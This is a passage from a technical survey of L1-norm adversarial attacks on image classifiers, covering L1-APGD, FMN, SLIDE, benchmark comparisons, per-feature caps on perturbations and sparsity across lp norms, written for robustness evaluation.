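Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, differs from SLIDE in two main ways. It projects onto the L1 budget and the valid range together, so it can reach perturbations that SLIDE misses by applying the two constraints one after the other. It also adjusts how many features it updates, so the tester supplies only the image, the budget and the number of steps, and doesn't have to choose a percentile or step size.

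The attack begins by updating 20% of the features (about 614 on CIFAR-10) at each step. After every 4% of the steps, it counts the features changed in the best perturbation so far and divides by 1.5 to get the number to update next. If the best perturbation changes 300 features, the following steps update 200. Croce and Hein saw this number settle at around twice the budget, close to what their theory predicts for the best single step.

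The step size starts at the full budget. If the number of updated features has stopped falling, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. If the number is still falling, the attack returns to the full step size and continues from the best perturbation.

A further refinement is to start with too large a budget. The attack spends 30% of its steps at three times the real budget, 30% at twice the budget and the remaining 40% at the budget itself, projecting the perturbation onto the smaller set each time the budget shrinks. This helps because the most damaging perturbations tend to lie at the edges of the permitted set, where they are hard to reach from inside, and the same points are in the interior of the larger sets.

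Croce and Hein tested the attack on 12 CIFAR-10 networks at an L1 budget of 12. The table shows the accuracy that remained on four of them, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. B&B starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between classes towards the original. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients.

| Attack | Network trained against L1 attacks | Against L2 attacks | Against L-infinity attacks | Defence that hides gradients |
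|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 79.4% |
| EAD | 64.6% | 37.7% | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| SLIDE | 66.6% | 32.3% | 19.7% | 33.3% |
| B&B | 62.4% | 35.2% | 18.7% | 72.6% |
| L1-APGD | 61.3% | 27.1% | 13.1% | 41.4% |
| Square Attack | 71.8% | 50.3% | 34.5% | 20.2% |

Each gradient attack ran for 100 steps, except EAD, which ran for 100 steps at each of its nine values of $c$. L1-APGD was the strongest on every network except the one that hides its gradients. Even with 25 steps, it beat SLIDE with 100 on the two networks where Croce and Hein varied the number of steps.

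L1-APGD's lead over B&B shrank when Croce and Hein allowed more computation. With ten restarts, B&B reduced the L2-trained network's accuracy to 24.2%, the same as L1-APGD with five restarts on each of two loss functions. On the L1-trained network, B&B was slightly stronger, leaving an accuracy of 59.9% compared with 60.3% for L1-APGD. They had trained that network on L1-APGD's perturbations, which may have made it slightly better at resisting L1-APGD than other attacks.

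### FMN: shrinking the budget during the search

An attack with a fixed budget has to be run again for each budget the tester wants to try. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with FMN, an attack that changes the budget as it searches. The tester supplies the image and the starting and final step sizes, but not a budget or a weight like EAD's $c$.

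Until FMN finds a first misclassification, it sets the budget by estimating the distance to the boundary:

$$\epsilon = \|\delta\|_1 + \frac{\text{lead of the correct class}}{\max_i |g_i|}$$

The fraction is the smallest L1 change that would reach the boundary if the network were linear. Once the attack has found a misclassified image, it adjusts the budget by a small percentage at a time, lowering it when the current image is misclassified and raising it otherwise. The percentage falls towards zero, so the perturbation moves back and forth across the boundary by less and less.

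Between these adjustments, FMN moves the image along the gradient and projects it onto the current budget. The gradient step changes almost every feature, and only the projection makes the perturbation sparse. FMN then clips the result, and Croce and Hein criticised this order of projecting before clipping. The order matters less than in a fixed-budget attack because FMN records the size of the perturbation after clipping, but it can still prevent the search from reaching some of the better perturbations.

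Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with B&B and with FAB, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary by a plane. They allowed about 1,000 forward passes per run and chose the best settings separately for each image. On three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, FMN's median L1 sizes were 3.04, 3.43 and 8.26, compared with 3.75, 4.29 and 8.62 for B&B. FAB's were larger still.

The gaps widened when each attack had to use the same settings for every image. On an MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, the median rose from 2.95 to 4.18 for FMN, from 5.81 to 49.83 for B&B and from 3.08 to 225.7 for FAB. A tester who ran FAB with only one configuration could have concluded that this network was extremely robust to L1 attacks. FMN also has settings, and *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version that tunes them automatically and starts with no limit on the budget.

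### When gradients give no useful direction

All these attacks can fail if a small change to a feature has no effect but a large one does. Tramèr and Boneh found a clear case of this in an MNIST network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. At an L1 budget of 10, SLIDE reduced the network's accuracy to 66.9%, while the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 15.0%. On an undefended network, SLIDE was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 13.0%, compared with 72.1% for the Pointwise Attack.

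They traced the problem to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore a pixel's brightness until it passed a threshold of about 0.3. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so their gradients are close to zero, even though turning a few of them white could change the output. L1 attacks depend on such large changes, so the threshold hides the most useful ones. FMN also slowed down on this kind of network. It needed 363 queries to get within 10% of its final L1 size on one such MNIST network, compared with 31 to 85 on the three CIFAR-10 networks.

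The last column of Croce and Hein's table shows a similar failure. B&B barely reduced the accuracy of the network in that column, and L1-APGD left accuracy twice as high as Square Attack did. Croce and Hein therefore combined L1-APGD with FAB and Square Attack in a package called L1-AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if every attack in it fails. The package reduced the network's accuracy to 16.9%.

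### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Most of these results come from the researchers who designed the winning attack, and the attacks they compared it with often had different amounts of computation. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, gives every attack the same networks, the same images and a limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image, forward and backward combined. A wrapper around the network counts the passes and, once an attack reaches the limit, returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation, because some programs return the last one they tried even if an earlier one was better.

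The fixed-budget attacks must split this allowance across runs at several budgets. Under the L1 norm, the benchmark starts at a budget of 10, doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success, and then narrows down the smallest budget that works. With ten runs, an attack that uses one forward and one backward pass per step gets about 100 steps in each.

The results give a curve of robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly, against the budget. A stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve. To turn this area into a score, Cinà and colleagues built a reference curve from the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. They then calculated

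$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where $\rho$ is the accuracy without an attack, $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve up to that budget. An attack that always matches the best known perturbation scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores 0%.

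In the earlier example, an attack finds perturbations of sizes 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 9 on five correctly classified images. If the best known sizes are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 6, then $\epsilon_0$ is 6. The area under each curve is the average size, with anything above 6 counted as 6. This area is 2.7 for the attack and 2.4 for the reference, so the score is $(6 - 2.7)/(6 - 2.4) \approx 92\%$.

The table shows the scores of the leading L1 attacks, averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. The CIFAR-10 figures for FMN and ALMA are averages of their published scores on the individual networks.

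| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 93.2% | 97.3% |
| L1-APGD | 90.9% | 98.0% |
| FMN | about 90% | not in the top five |
| APGD aimed at several target classes in turn | 85.4% | 94.8% |
| EAD | about 70% | 90.7% |
| ALMA | about 70% | 92.5% |

PDPGD, published by Matyasko and Chau in 2021, uses a shrinkage step like EAD's. But it adjusts the weight between misclassification and the size of the change during the search, so it doesn't have to restart for each weight. ALMA also adjusts this weight during its search. A one-step gradient attack scored only 28% under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, even though the benchmark searched for the attack's best budget on every image.

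The scores behind these averages varied widely between networks. EAD scored 86% on one CIFAR-10 network and 48% on another, and ALMA's scores ranged from 17% to 97%. The attacks also differed in speed. On ImageNet, L1-APGD took more than three times as long as PDPGD and scored 0.7 points higher, while EAD took less than a quarter of PDPGD's time.

The scores are relative to the best perturbations found by the tested attacks, all of which use gradients. One of the five CIFAR-10 networks has a gradient-hiding defence by Xiao and colleagues, who also designed the defence in the last column of Croce and Hein's table. L1-APGD scored 91% on this network, but a gradient-free attack might well have found smaller perturbations, which would have lowered that score.

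### Different programs for the same attack

Cinà and colleagues tested every available version of each attack, using six software libraries and the original researchers' code. The original L1-APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. On one network, the scores were 97% and 3%.

The main difference was that ART's version starts by default from five random points for each budget, while the original starts from one. The extra starts used up the benchmark's allowance of 2,000 passes before the attack had tried smaller budgets. The low score of ART's version is therefore partly a result of this limit, and it might do much better without it.

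EAD's score also depended on the library: it was about 70% in Foolbox and 53% in ART. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between the leading attacks, so testers should report the library, the settings and the number of passes along with the attack's name.

### The three main attacks in 2026

AttackBench did not test SLIDE. Shirian and colleagues tested it alongside L1-APGD and FMN in 2026, as the starting point for their study of capped attacks. The table gives the three attacks' success rates without a cap, at an L1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. None of the networks had been trained to resist attacks.

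| Images and network | L1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 96.9% | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 97.4% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 86.3% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 63.5% | 71.1% | 76.0% |

A budget of 4, only a third of the usual one for CIFAR-10, was enough to fool undefended networks on nearly every image. L1-APGD and FMN performed almost equally well on four of the six networks, and SLIDE was usually a few points behind.

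The order changed on ViT-B/16, the only transformer in the table. L1-APGD came last, 12.5 points behind FMN, so it missed successful perturbations within the budget for at least 12.5% of the images. A tester who relied on L1-APGD alone because of its strong record on convolutional networks would have overestimated this network's robustness.

### How far the attacks are from the true minimum

Comparing attacks with each other cannot show whether they all miss much smaller perturbations. Exact methods can find the true minimum in principle, but *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. For large, normally trained networks, exact methods require far too much computation.

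In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a very small network, with three layers of 24 units each, that classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They also trained a second version to resist attacks. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they first ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, adapted to the L1 norm. They then used Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. By repeatedly narrowing the range of possible distances, they found the minimum distance to within 0.001.

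The L1 norm made this harder, because Reluplex had to handle an absolute value for each of the 784 pixels. On the version trained to resist attacks, 64 of the 90 searches finished. In those cases, the attack's L1 size averaged 6.44, and the true minimum averaged 6.36. The average improvement per case was 6.3%, compared with a difference of roughly 1% between the two averages, which suggests that the biggest relative gaps occurred where the distances were small.

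On the ordinary network, only 6 of the 90 searches finished, with an average improvement of 35%. Carlini and colleagues consider six too few to draw a conclusion. Those six cases were also unusual, since the attack's perturbations averaged 1.94 in them, compared with 7.55 over all 90.

Even where the averages were close, the results for single images could be far off. For both networks and both norms, L1 and L-infinity, the true minimum was often 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. If an attack finds a change with an L1 size of 5 for an image, the true minimum could be 3 or 3.5. An average over many images is more reliable than the result for any one of them.

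The large gaps arose because the gradient at the original image led away from the closest adversarial example, and the attack settled in a worse local minimum. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the true minimum, the attack found it, but small random moves did not help much. An attack that did badly for one target digit also tended to do badly for the others on the same image, so repeating the attack with a different target is unlikely to reveal the error.

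## How far an L1 attack can be spread out

A tester can shift an attack gradually from a few large changes to many small ones by keeping the L1 budget fixed and lowering a cap on the change to any single feature.

Shirian and colleagues did this in October 2026 with three existing L1 attacks. Without most of their large changes, the attacks still fooled ordinary image classifiers on almost as many images. In the same month, Shirian and Vadaei reported that attacks on robust classifiers succeed more often if they concentrate a fixed L1 budget on influential regions. The two results need not conflict, because they come from different parts of the range.

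### An L1 budget with a cap

With a budget $B$ and a cap $c$, Shirian and colleagues allowed every perturbation that meets three conditions:

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

A cap of 1 gives the ordinary L1 setting. They then lowered the cap from 64/255 to 2/255, halving it each time.

On CIFAR-10, an attack that uses its full L1 budget of 4 must change at least 64 of the 3,072 features if each change is capped at 16/255, and at least 510 if the cap is 2/255. Spreading the same budget evenly would change every feature by about a third of 1/255, so even the tightest cap allows changes six times as large. The experiment therefore covers only the concentrated part of the range, well short of an even spread.

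Earlier work had already put caps on sparse attacks. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, added limits on each component to an attack that changes as few pixels as possible, and let pixels change only where the image already varies a lot. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, also limited how far each pixel can move. Both groups built new attacks, whereas Shirian and colleagues kept the objectives and update rules of existing attacks and changed only the limits.

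### Projection under a cap

After each step, the attack projects the proposed perturbation $v$ onto all three limits at once:

$$z_i = \text{sign}(v_i)\,\min\big(\max(|v_i| - \lambda,\, 0),\; r_i\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the most that feature $i$ can change, which is the smaller of the cap and the distance to the end of the valid range. As in SLIDE's projection, every change shrinks by the same amount $\lambda$, or to zero if it is smaller than $\lambda$. Any change still larger than $r_i$ then shrinks to $r_i$.

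If the result with $\lambda = 0$ is within the L1 budget $B$, the attack keeps it. Otherwise it uses the $\lambda$ that makes the total change equal to $B$. The total never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so the attack can find this value by bisection. It starts with the interval from 0 to the largest proposed change, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the answer and repeats. Shirian and colleagues used 32 halvings.

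Suppose an attack proposes changes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under a budget of 0.5 and a cap of 0.3, and the valid range is wide enough not to matter. With $\lambda = 0$, the cap alone gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, a total of 0.7, which exceeds the budget. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the changes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which use exactly the budget.

*L1 Projections with Box Constraints* (2010) covers a more general version of the problem, in which the limits on a feature can exclude zero. An attack can always leave a feature unchanged, so its projection never has to reverse the sign of a change.

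### Results on ordinary classifiers

The main experiment ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN for 100 steps each on six classifiers that had not been trained against attacks, giving 18 settings. For each setting, Shirian and colleagues looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate. The table gives that cap and the success rate under it, for an L1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet.

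| Images and network | L1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255: 92.7% | 32/255: 88.6% | 16/255: 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 8/255: 93.0% | 32/255: 88.1% | 16/255: 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255: 93.9% | 32/255: 91.8% | 8/255: 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 2/255: 98.3% | 8/255: 87.3% | 2/255: 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255: 85.0% | 8/255: 83.4% | 8/255: 88.8% |
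| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255: 67.3% | 8/255: 68.3% | 16/255: 74.0% |

No setting needed a cap above 32/255. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate. The median peak change fell by 80%, and effective support, which is roughly the number of features the perturbation is spread over, rose by 177%.

The 97% is partly a product of the method, because a cap was selected only if it kept at least 95% of the original success. The tightness of the selected caps is more informative. Their median was 8/255, and it was the same when Shirian and colleagues required only 90% of the original success. It rose to 32/255 when they required 99%. The last few percent of an attack's successes therefore depend on larger changes than the rest.

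Doubling the budget, from 2 to 4 on the CIFAR images or from 10 to 20 on ImageNet, led to a tighter selected cap in 10 of the 18 settings and never to a looser one. Shirian and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives an attack more room to redistribute its changes. An attack with more budget than it needs to cross the boundary can also use some of it on less influential features.

### When a cap improves the attack

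A tighter cap can help an imperfect search find a stronger attack, even though it cannot strengthen the best possible attack. L1-APGD fooled ViT-B/16 on 63.5% of the images without a cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255.

This makes the retention figures less informative. By the study's definition, L1-APGD kept 106% of its success on ViT-B/16 at 4/255. Measured against the 78.75% it reached at 32/255, it kept only 85%, so the 4/255 cap would have failed the 95% test. SLIDE's figures have a different weakness, because its uncapped runs used the older projection from its original code, while its capped runs used the exact projection, which Croce and Hein had found to strengthen attacks. The better projection may therefore hide some of SLIDE's loss under the cap.

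Shirian and colleagues measured how the results changed with more computation. On 700 ImageNet images and ResNet-50, L1-APGD did 4 percentage points better with a cap of 64/255 than without one. Five runs per image halved that gap, raising the uncapped attack from 88.7% to 92.4% and the capped one from 92.7% to 94.4%. So the uncapped attack had been missing perturbations that more runs could find.

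The main result for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 held under stronger attacks. With five restarts, L1-APGD had a success rate of 98.1% without a cap and 93.9% with a cap of 16/255, so it kept 95.8% of its successes. FMN kept 96.3% when run for 500 steps instead of 100. The uncapped attacks were close to the best available: on a sample of 1,000 images, L1-AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5%, compared with 96.2% for L1-APGD and 95.7% for FMN.

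### Different shapes at the same L1 size

Shirian and colleagues compared the shapes of capped and uncapped perturbations at equal realised L1 size. They measured the L1 size of each successful capped perturbation, then reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget. The two realised sizes differed by less than 0.001% in 95% of pairs.

The capped and uncapped perturbations still differed in shape. L1-APGD's median peak change on CIFAR-10 was 0.306 without a cap and 0.063 with one. On ImageNet it was 0.457 without a cap and 0.016 with one, or about 117 and 4 steps in an 8-bit image. On CIFAR-10, the most heavily changed 1% of features, about 31 of them, accounted for 73% of the uncapped perturbation and 48% of the capped one.

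SLIDE's perturbations changed less, partly because its caps were looser. On CIFAR-10, the cap raised the median effective support from 38 features to 55. On ImageNet, its uncapped perturbations were already fairly spread out, with an effective support of about 500, and the cap roughly doubled this.

The uncapped L1-APGD succeeded on 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.0% of the ImageNet images on which the capped attack had already succeeded. One L1 size therefore often allows two quite different successful perturbations of the same image. These rates cannot show which version is stronger overall, because they leave out the images on which the capped attack failed.

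### Clipping a finished perturbation

Running an ordinary L1 attack and then cutting its largest changes down to a cap can be much less effective than applying the cap throughout the attack. Shirian and colleagues compared the two methods on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255. L1-APGD's success rate was 46.7% when its changes were clipped afterwards and 92.2% when the cap applied throughout. For FMN, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%.

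FMN probably lost more because its images lie just across the boundary, where removing almost any part of the change moves them back. L1-APGD pushes many of its images far enough past the boundary that they stay adversarial after some clipping. A tester who clipped the changes after the attack would have concluded that FMN depends almost entirely on large changes, although it can succeed without them.

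### Measured visual difference

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Shirian and colleagues also used LPIPS and DISTS to measure how different the altered images looked. Both are learned measures of image similarity, and lower values mean that two images are more alike.

| Attack and cap | Success rate | Median LPIPS | Median DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD, no cap | 89.4% | 0.0155 | 0.0194 |
| L1-APGD, 4/255 | 85.5% | 0.0049 | 0.0074 |
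| SLIDE, no cap | 86.6% | 0.0098 | 0.0126 |
| SLIDE, 8/255 | 83.7% | 0.0073 | 0.0104 |
| FMN, no cap | 90.1% | 0.0041 | 0.0065 |
| FMN, 8/255 | 88.6% | 0.0025 | 0.0044 |

The cap lowered both LPIPS and DISTS for all three attacks. The drops were largest for L1-APGD, at 68% for LPIPS and 62% for DISTS. The same was true among images on which an attack succeeded both with and without the cap, so the drops did not come from comparing different sets of images.

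The choice of attack mattered about as much as the cap. FMN without a cap scored lower on both measures than L1-APGD with one, probably because FMN stops at smaller perturbations while L1-APGD tends to use its whole budget. Across all successful perturbations, the peak change was only moderately correlated with LPIPS (0.34) and DISTS (0.42). Shirian and colleagues did not show the images to people and do not claim that the capped changes are invisible.

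### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Shirian and colleagues found no consistent pattern on models trained this way. The table gives the tightest cap that kept 95% of the uncapped success rate, with the same L1 budgets as before.

| Network trained to resist | Images | L1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
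| L1 attacks | CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks | CIFAR-10 | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| L-infinity attacks | CIFAR-10 | no cap passed | 64/255 |
| L-infinity attacks | ImageNet | no cap passed | 4/255 |

L1-APGD relied most on its largest changes when attacking networks trained against L-infinity attacks. A plausible explanation is that such training teaches a network to withstand small changes to any number of pixels, and a tight cap on the size of each change limits the attack to changes of that kind. Shirian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

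The attacks rarely succeeded on these networks, which makes the selected caps less reliable. On the network trained against L1 attacks, L1-APGD fooled 8.7% of the images without a cap. SLIDE's cap of 4/255 in the last row is based on an uncapped success rate of 6.0%, or 44 of 731 images. If the cap had reduced that number by three, it would have failed the 95% test. L1-APGD fooled about 152 of the same 731 images, so SLIDE's result is weak evidence of what the network can withstand.

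### Steering a nearly even perturbation

Shirian and Vadaei worked with much denser attacks. They drew a random cap of around 12/255 for each pixel, and their mean L1 budget was 4/255, which is a total of about 48 on CIFAR-10. An attack must change about a third of the features to use that whole budget. With the other study's total budget of 4, an attack capped at 16/255 per feature has to change only 2% of the features.

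Their attack begins by estimating how much each pixel matters. It computes the gradient of the correct class's score on the original image, averages the absolute values over the three colours, and rescales the result so that the average importance $M_i$ is 1. It then adds a reward to the usual loss. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the reward is

$$\frac{\lambda}{n b} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (M_i - 1)\,|\delta_i|$$

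where $b$ is the mean L1 budget and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. Changing a pixel with an importance of 3 earns 2 per unit of change, and changing one with an importance of 0.4 costs 0.6. A perfectly even perturbation earns nothing. The reward doesn't forbid any change or enlarge the budget, and only affects where the attack prefers to spend it.

They compared this attack with three general-purpose ones under the same limits: APGD with two loss functions, and PMA, which targets the gap in probability between the correct class and the most probable wrong one. The guided attack beat the best of the three on all ten robust networks, by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points. The average success rate rose from 13.4% to 20.3% on CIFAR-10, from 28.2% to 33.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 31.6% to 44.5% on ImageNet.

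The general-purpose attacks spread their changes almost evenly. They put about 11% of the L1 size into the most important 10% of pixels, while the guided attack put 19% to 30% there. The guided attack's total L1 size was no larger than theirs.

Part of the gain from guidance came from making the perturbation uneven, regardless of which pixels changed more. The attack succeeded on 10.2% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images without guidance, 14.2% with randomly shuffled importance values and 19.6% with the real values. As guidance increased, success peaked at 20.6% with $\lambda = 0.35$ and then fell to 14.7% with $\lambda = 1$, even though the important pixels received an even larger share of the perturbation.

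The guided perturbations were also more visible by the usual measures. On CIFAR-10, the average peak change rose from 11–12/255 to about 17/255. Their LPIPS was higher than that of the other three attacks, by 16% to 33% on CIFAR-10 and 19% to 22% on ImageNet.

### Specialised L1 attacks under the same caps

General-purpose attacks are weak baselines under an L1 budget because they are not designed to choose a few influential features. Shirian and Vadaei therefore also adapted L1-APGD and FMN to the paper's limits and ran them on three of the networks. The table's last column gives L1-APGD's success rate without caps, at the conventional total budgets of 12 on the CIFAR images and 60 on ImageNet.

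| Images and network | Guided attack, capped | FMN, capped | L1-APGD, capped | L1-APGD, uncapped, smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 18.0% | 22.9% | 32.6% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 32.5% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 36.0% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 44.5% |

The adapted L1-APGD was much stronger than the guided attack on all three networks, so Shirian and Vadaei present their guidance as an improvement to general-purpose attacks and do not claim to have the best L1 attack.

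The last two columns differ in both caps and budgets, but the budgets can't explain the lower success rate on the two CIFAR networks. The capped attack had four times the L1 budget there, and a larger budget never weakens the best possible attack. The fall from 84.0% to 32.6% must therefore come from the caps or from a poorer search under them. If the search was reasonably good, large changes matter a great deal on these networks. On ImageNet, the capped attack had 39 times the budget and a higher success rate, so the effects of the caps and budgets can't be separated.

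### Why both results can hold

Shirian and colleagues started with highly concentrated perturbations and spread them out, but only to the point where the attacks still kept most of their success. Even the capped L1-APGD perturbations in their matched comparison had an effective support of only 1% to 3% of the features. Shirian and Vadaei instead started with general-purpose attacks on CIFAR-10 that had an effective support of more than 80% of the pixels, and guidance reduced this to 40%.

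Both results are consistent with a success rate that changes little while the perturbation is concentrated in a few large changes and falls as it approaches an even spread. The attacker's gain on a linear classifier follows the same pattern.

The networks and budgets also differed. On ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, attacks often needed less than the allowed total of 4, so they could succeed even if they used some of it inefficiently. The robust networks withstood most attacks even at a total of about 48. When an attack can barely reach the decision boundary, any more efficient use of the budget helps.

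In both studies, concentrating the changes helped attacks on XCiT-S12, a transformer trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, L1-APGD kept less than 95% of its success under every cap. With a budget of about 48, guidance raised the success rate from 17.0% to 22.5%. More concentrated perturbations also changed the images' appearance more in both studies, as measured by LPIPS and DISTS. Neither study tested one network across the full range from a few large changes to an even spread, so the point at which success begins to fall steeply is still unknown.

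### Norms between L1 and L2

A tester can also move along the range by changing the norm. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, studied p-norms with $p$ between 1 and 2. For a linear score with weights $w_i$, and ignoring the valid range, the best perturbation within a p-norm budget changes each feature in proportion to

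$$|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

The changes are proportional to the weights when $p = 2$ and to the squared weights when $p = 1.5$. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent on the weights grows without limit, and the change becomes concentrated entirely on the most influential feature.

To measure how sparse a perturbation is, Duhme and colleagues used two statistics. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, sorts the absolute changes from smallest to largest, $c_1 \le \dots \le c_n$, and computes

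$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{c_k}{\|c\|_1} \cdot \frac{n - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n}$$

The Hoyer measure compares the L1 and L2 sizes:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|c\|_1 / \|c\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The Hoyer measure and the Gini index are both 0 when every feature changes by the same absolute amount. If only one feature changes, the Hoyer measure is 1 and the Gini index is $1 - 1/n$. The table shows both measures for the earlier five-feature linear model, with weights of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

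| Norm that limits the attack | Share of the L1 size on each feature | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0 | 0 |
| $p = 2$ | 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25%, 6.25% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| $p = 1.5$ | 74%, 19%, 5%, 1%, 1% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| $p = 1.3$ | 90%, 9%, 0.9%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| $p = 1$ | 100%, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 1 |

The ratio of the L1 size to the L2 size is the square root of effective support, so among images of the same size, a perturbation with larger effective support always has a lower Hoyer measure. The two measures have very different scales. When a cap raised L1-APGD's effective support on CIFAR-10 from 37 features to 90, the Hoyer measure fell only from 0.91 to 0.84.

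Duhme and colleagues chose the two measures based on *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008), which lists six properties that a good measure should have. Of the measures it compares, only the Gini index has all six. The Hoyer measure lacks one because its value changes when every entry is duplicated, but this doesn't matter if the number of features is fixed.

### How the attack works between the norms

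No efficient projection is available for norms between L1 and L2, so Duhme and colleagues used a Frank-Wolfe attack. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) had developed the method in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* to show users what would have to change in an image for a classifier to choose another class. The attack's step size shrinks with the square root of the number of steps and adapts to the progress of the search.

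Boreiko and colleagues chose $p = 1.5$ as a compromise between the L1 norm, which gave single pixels unnatural, extreme colours, and the L2 norm, which spread the changes into the background. They asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge 94 images. The researchers found the changes "subtle, yet understandable" in 49% of cases for $p = 1.5$, 42% for L2 and 35% for L1. Those changes were meant to be seen and understood, so the ratings are weak evidence about which attacks people would overlook.

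### Matching attacks by accuracy

Budgets in different norms are hard to compare, so Duhme and colleagues matched attacks by their effect. For each network, dataset and value of $p$, they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its original level. For example, if a network had 90% accuracy, the attacks in every norm would reduce it to 30%. They did this for nine convolutional and transformer networks on four image datasets.

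Accuracy matching shows what equally damaging perturbations look like, but their L1 sizes may differ from one norm to the next. A comparison at a fixed L1 budget shows how much damage perturbations of equal L1 size can do.

Duhme and colleagues introduced three measures of smoothness alongside the two sparsity measures. Two measure how much the perturbation changes when it is blurred or filtered, since a smooth pattern changes little. The third measures the error in predicting each pixel from the slope of the perturbation around it. As $p$ increased, smoothness generally rose and sparsity fell. Smoothness levelled off at about $p = 1.4$, and sparsity fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8. The best balance between the two was at about 1.3 for convolutional networks and typically between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers.

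The method almost guaranteed that the best $p$ would fall between 1 and 2. Duhme and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and looked for the $p$ at which the lowest of the five scores was highest. A norm therefore scores 0 if any measure reaches its minimum there. Smoothness tends to be lowest near $p = 1$ and sparsity near $p = 2$, so neither end was likely to be chosen. The result is useful to someone who values both properties equally, but it doesn't show that attacks with intermediate norms are more damaging or harder to see.

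The size of the perturbation may also have influenced the smoothness scores. The third measure uses the L2 size of its error, so halving every change would halve the error and make the same pattern score as smoother. An L2 attack usually needs the smallest L2 size to do a given amount of damage. Some of the apparent gain in smoothness towards $p = 2$ could therefore come from smaller perturbations.

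Sparsity peaked at around $p = 1.3$, whereas the linear account predicts a peak at $p = 1$. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to their use of L1-APGD at $p = 1$ and the Frank-Wolfe attack at all other values. On most networks, L1-APGD changed more pixels at $p = 1$ than the Frank-Wolfe attack did at $p = 1.01$, although the two norms are almost the same. The concentration of a perturbation therefore depends on the attack algorithm as well as on the norm limit.

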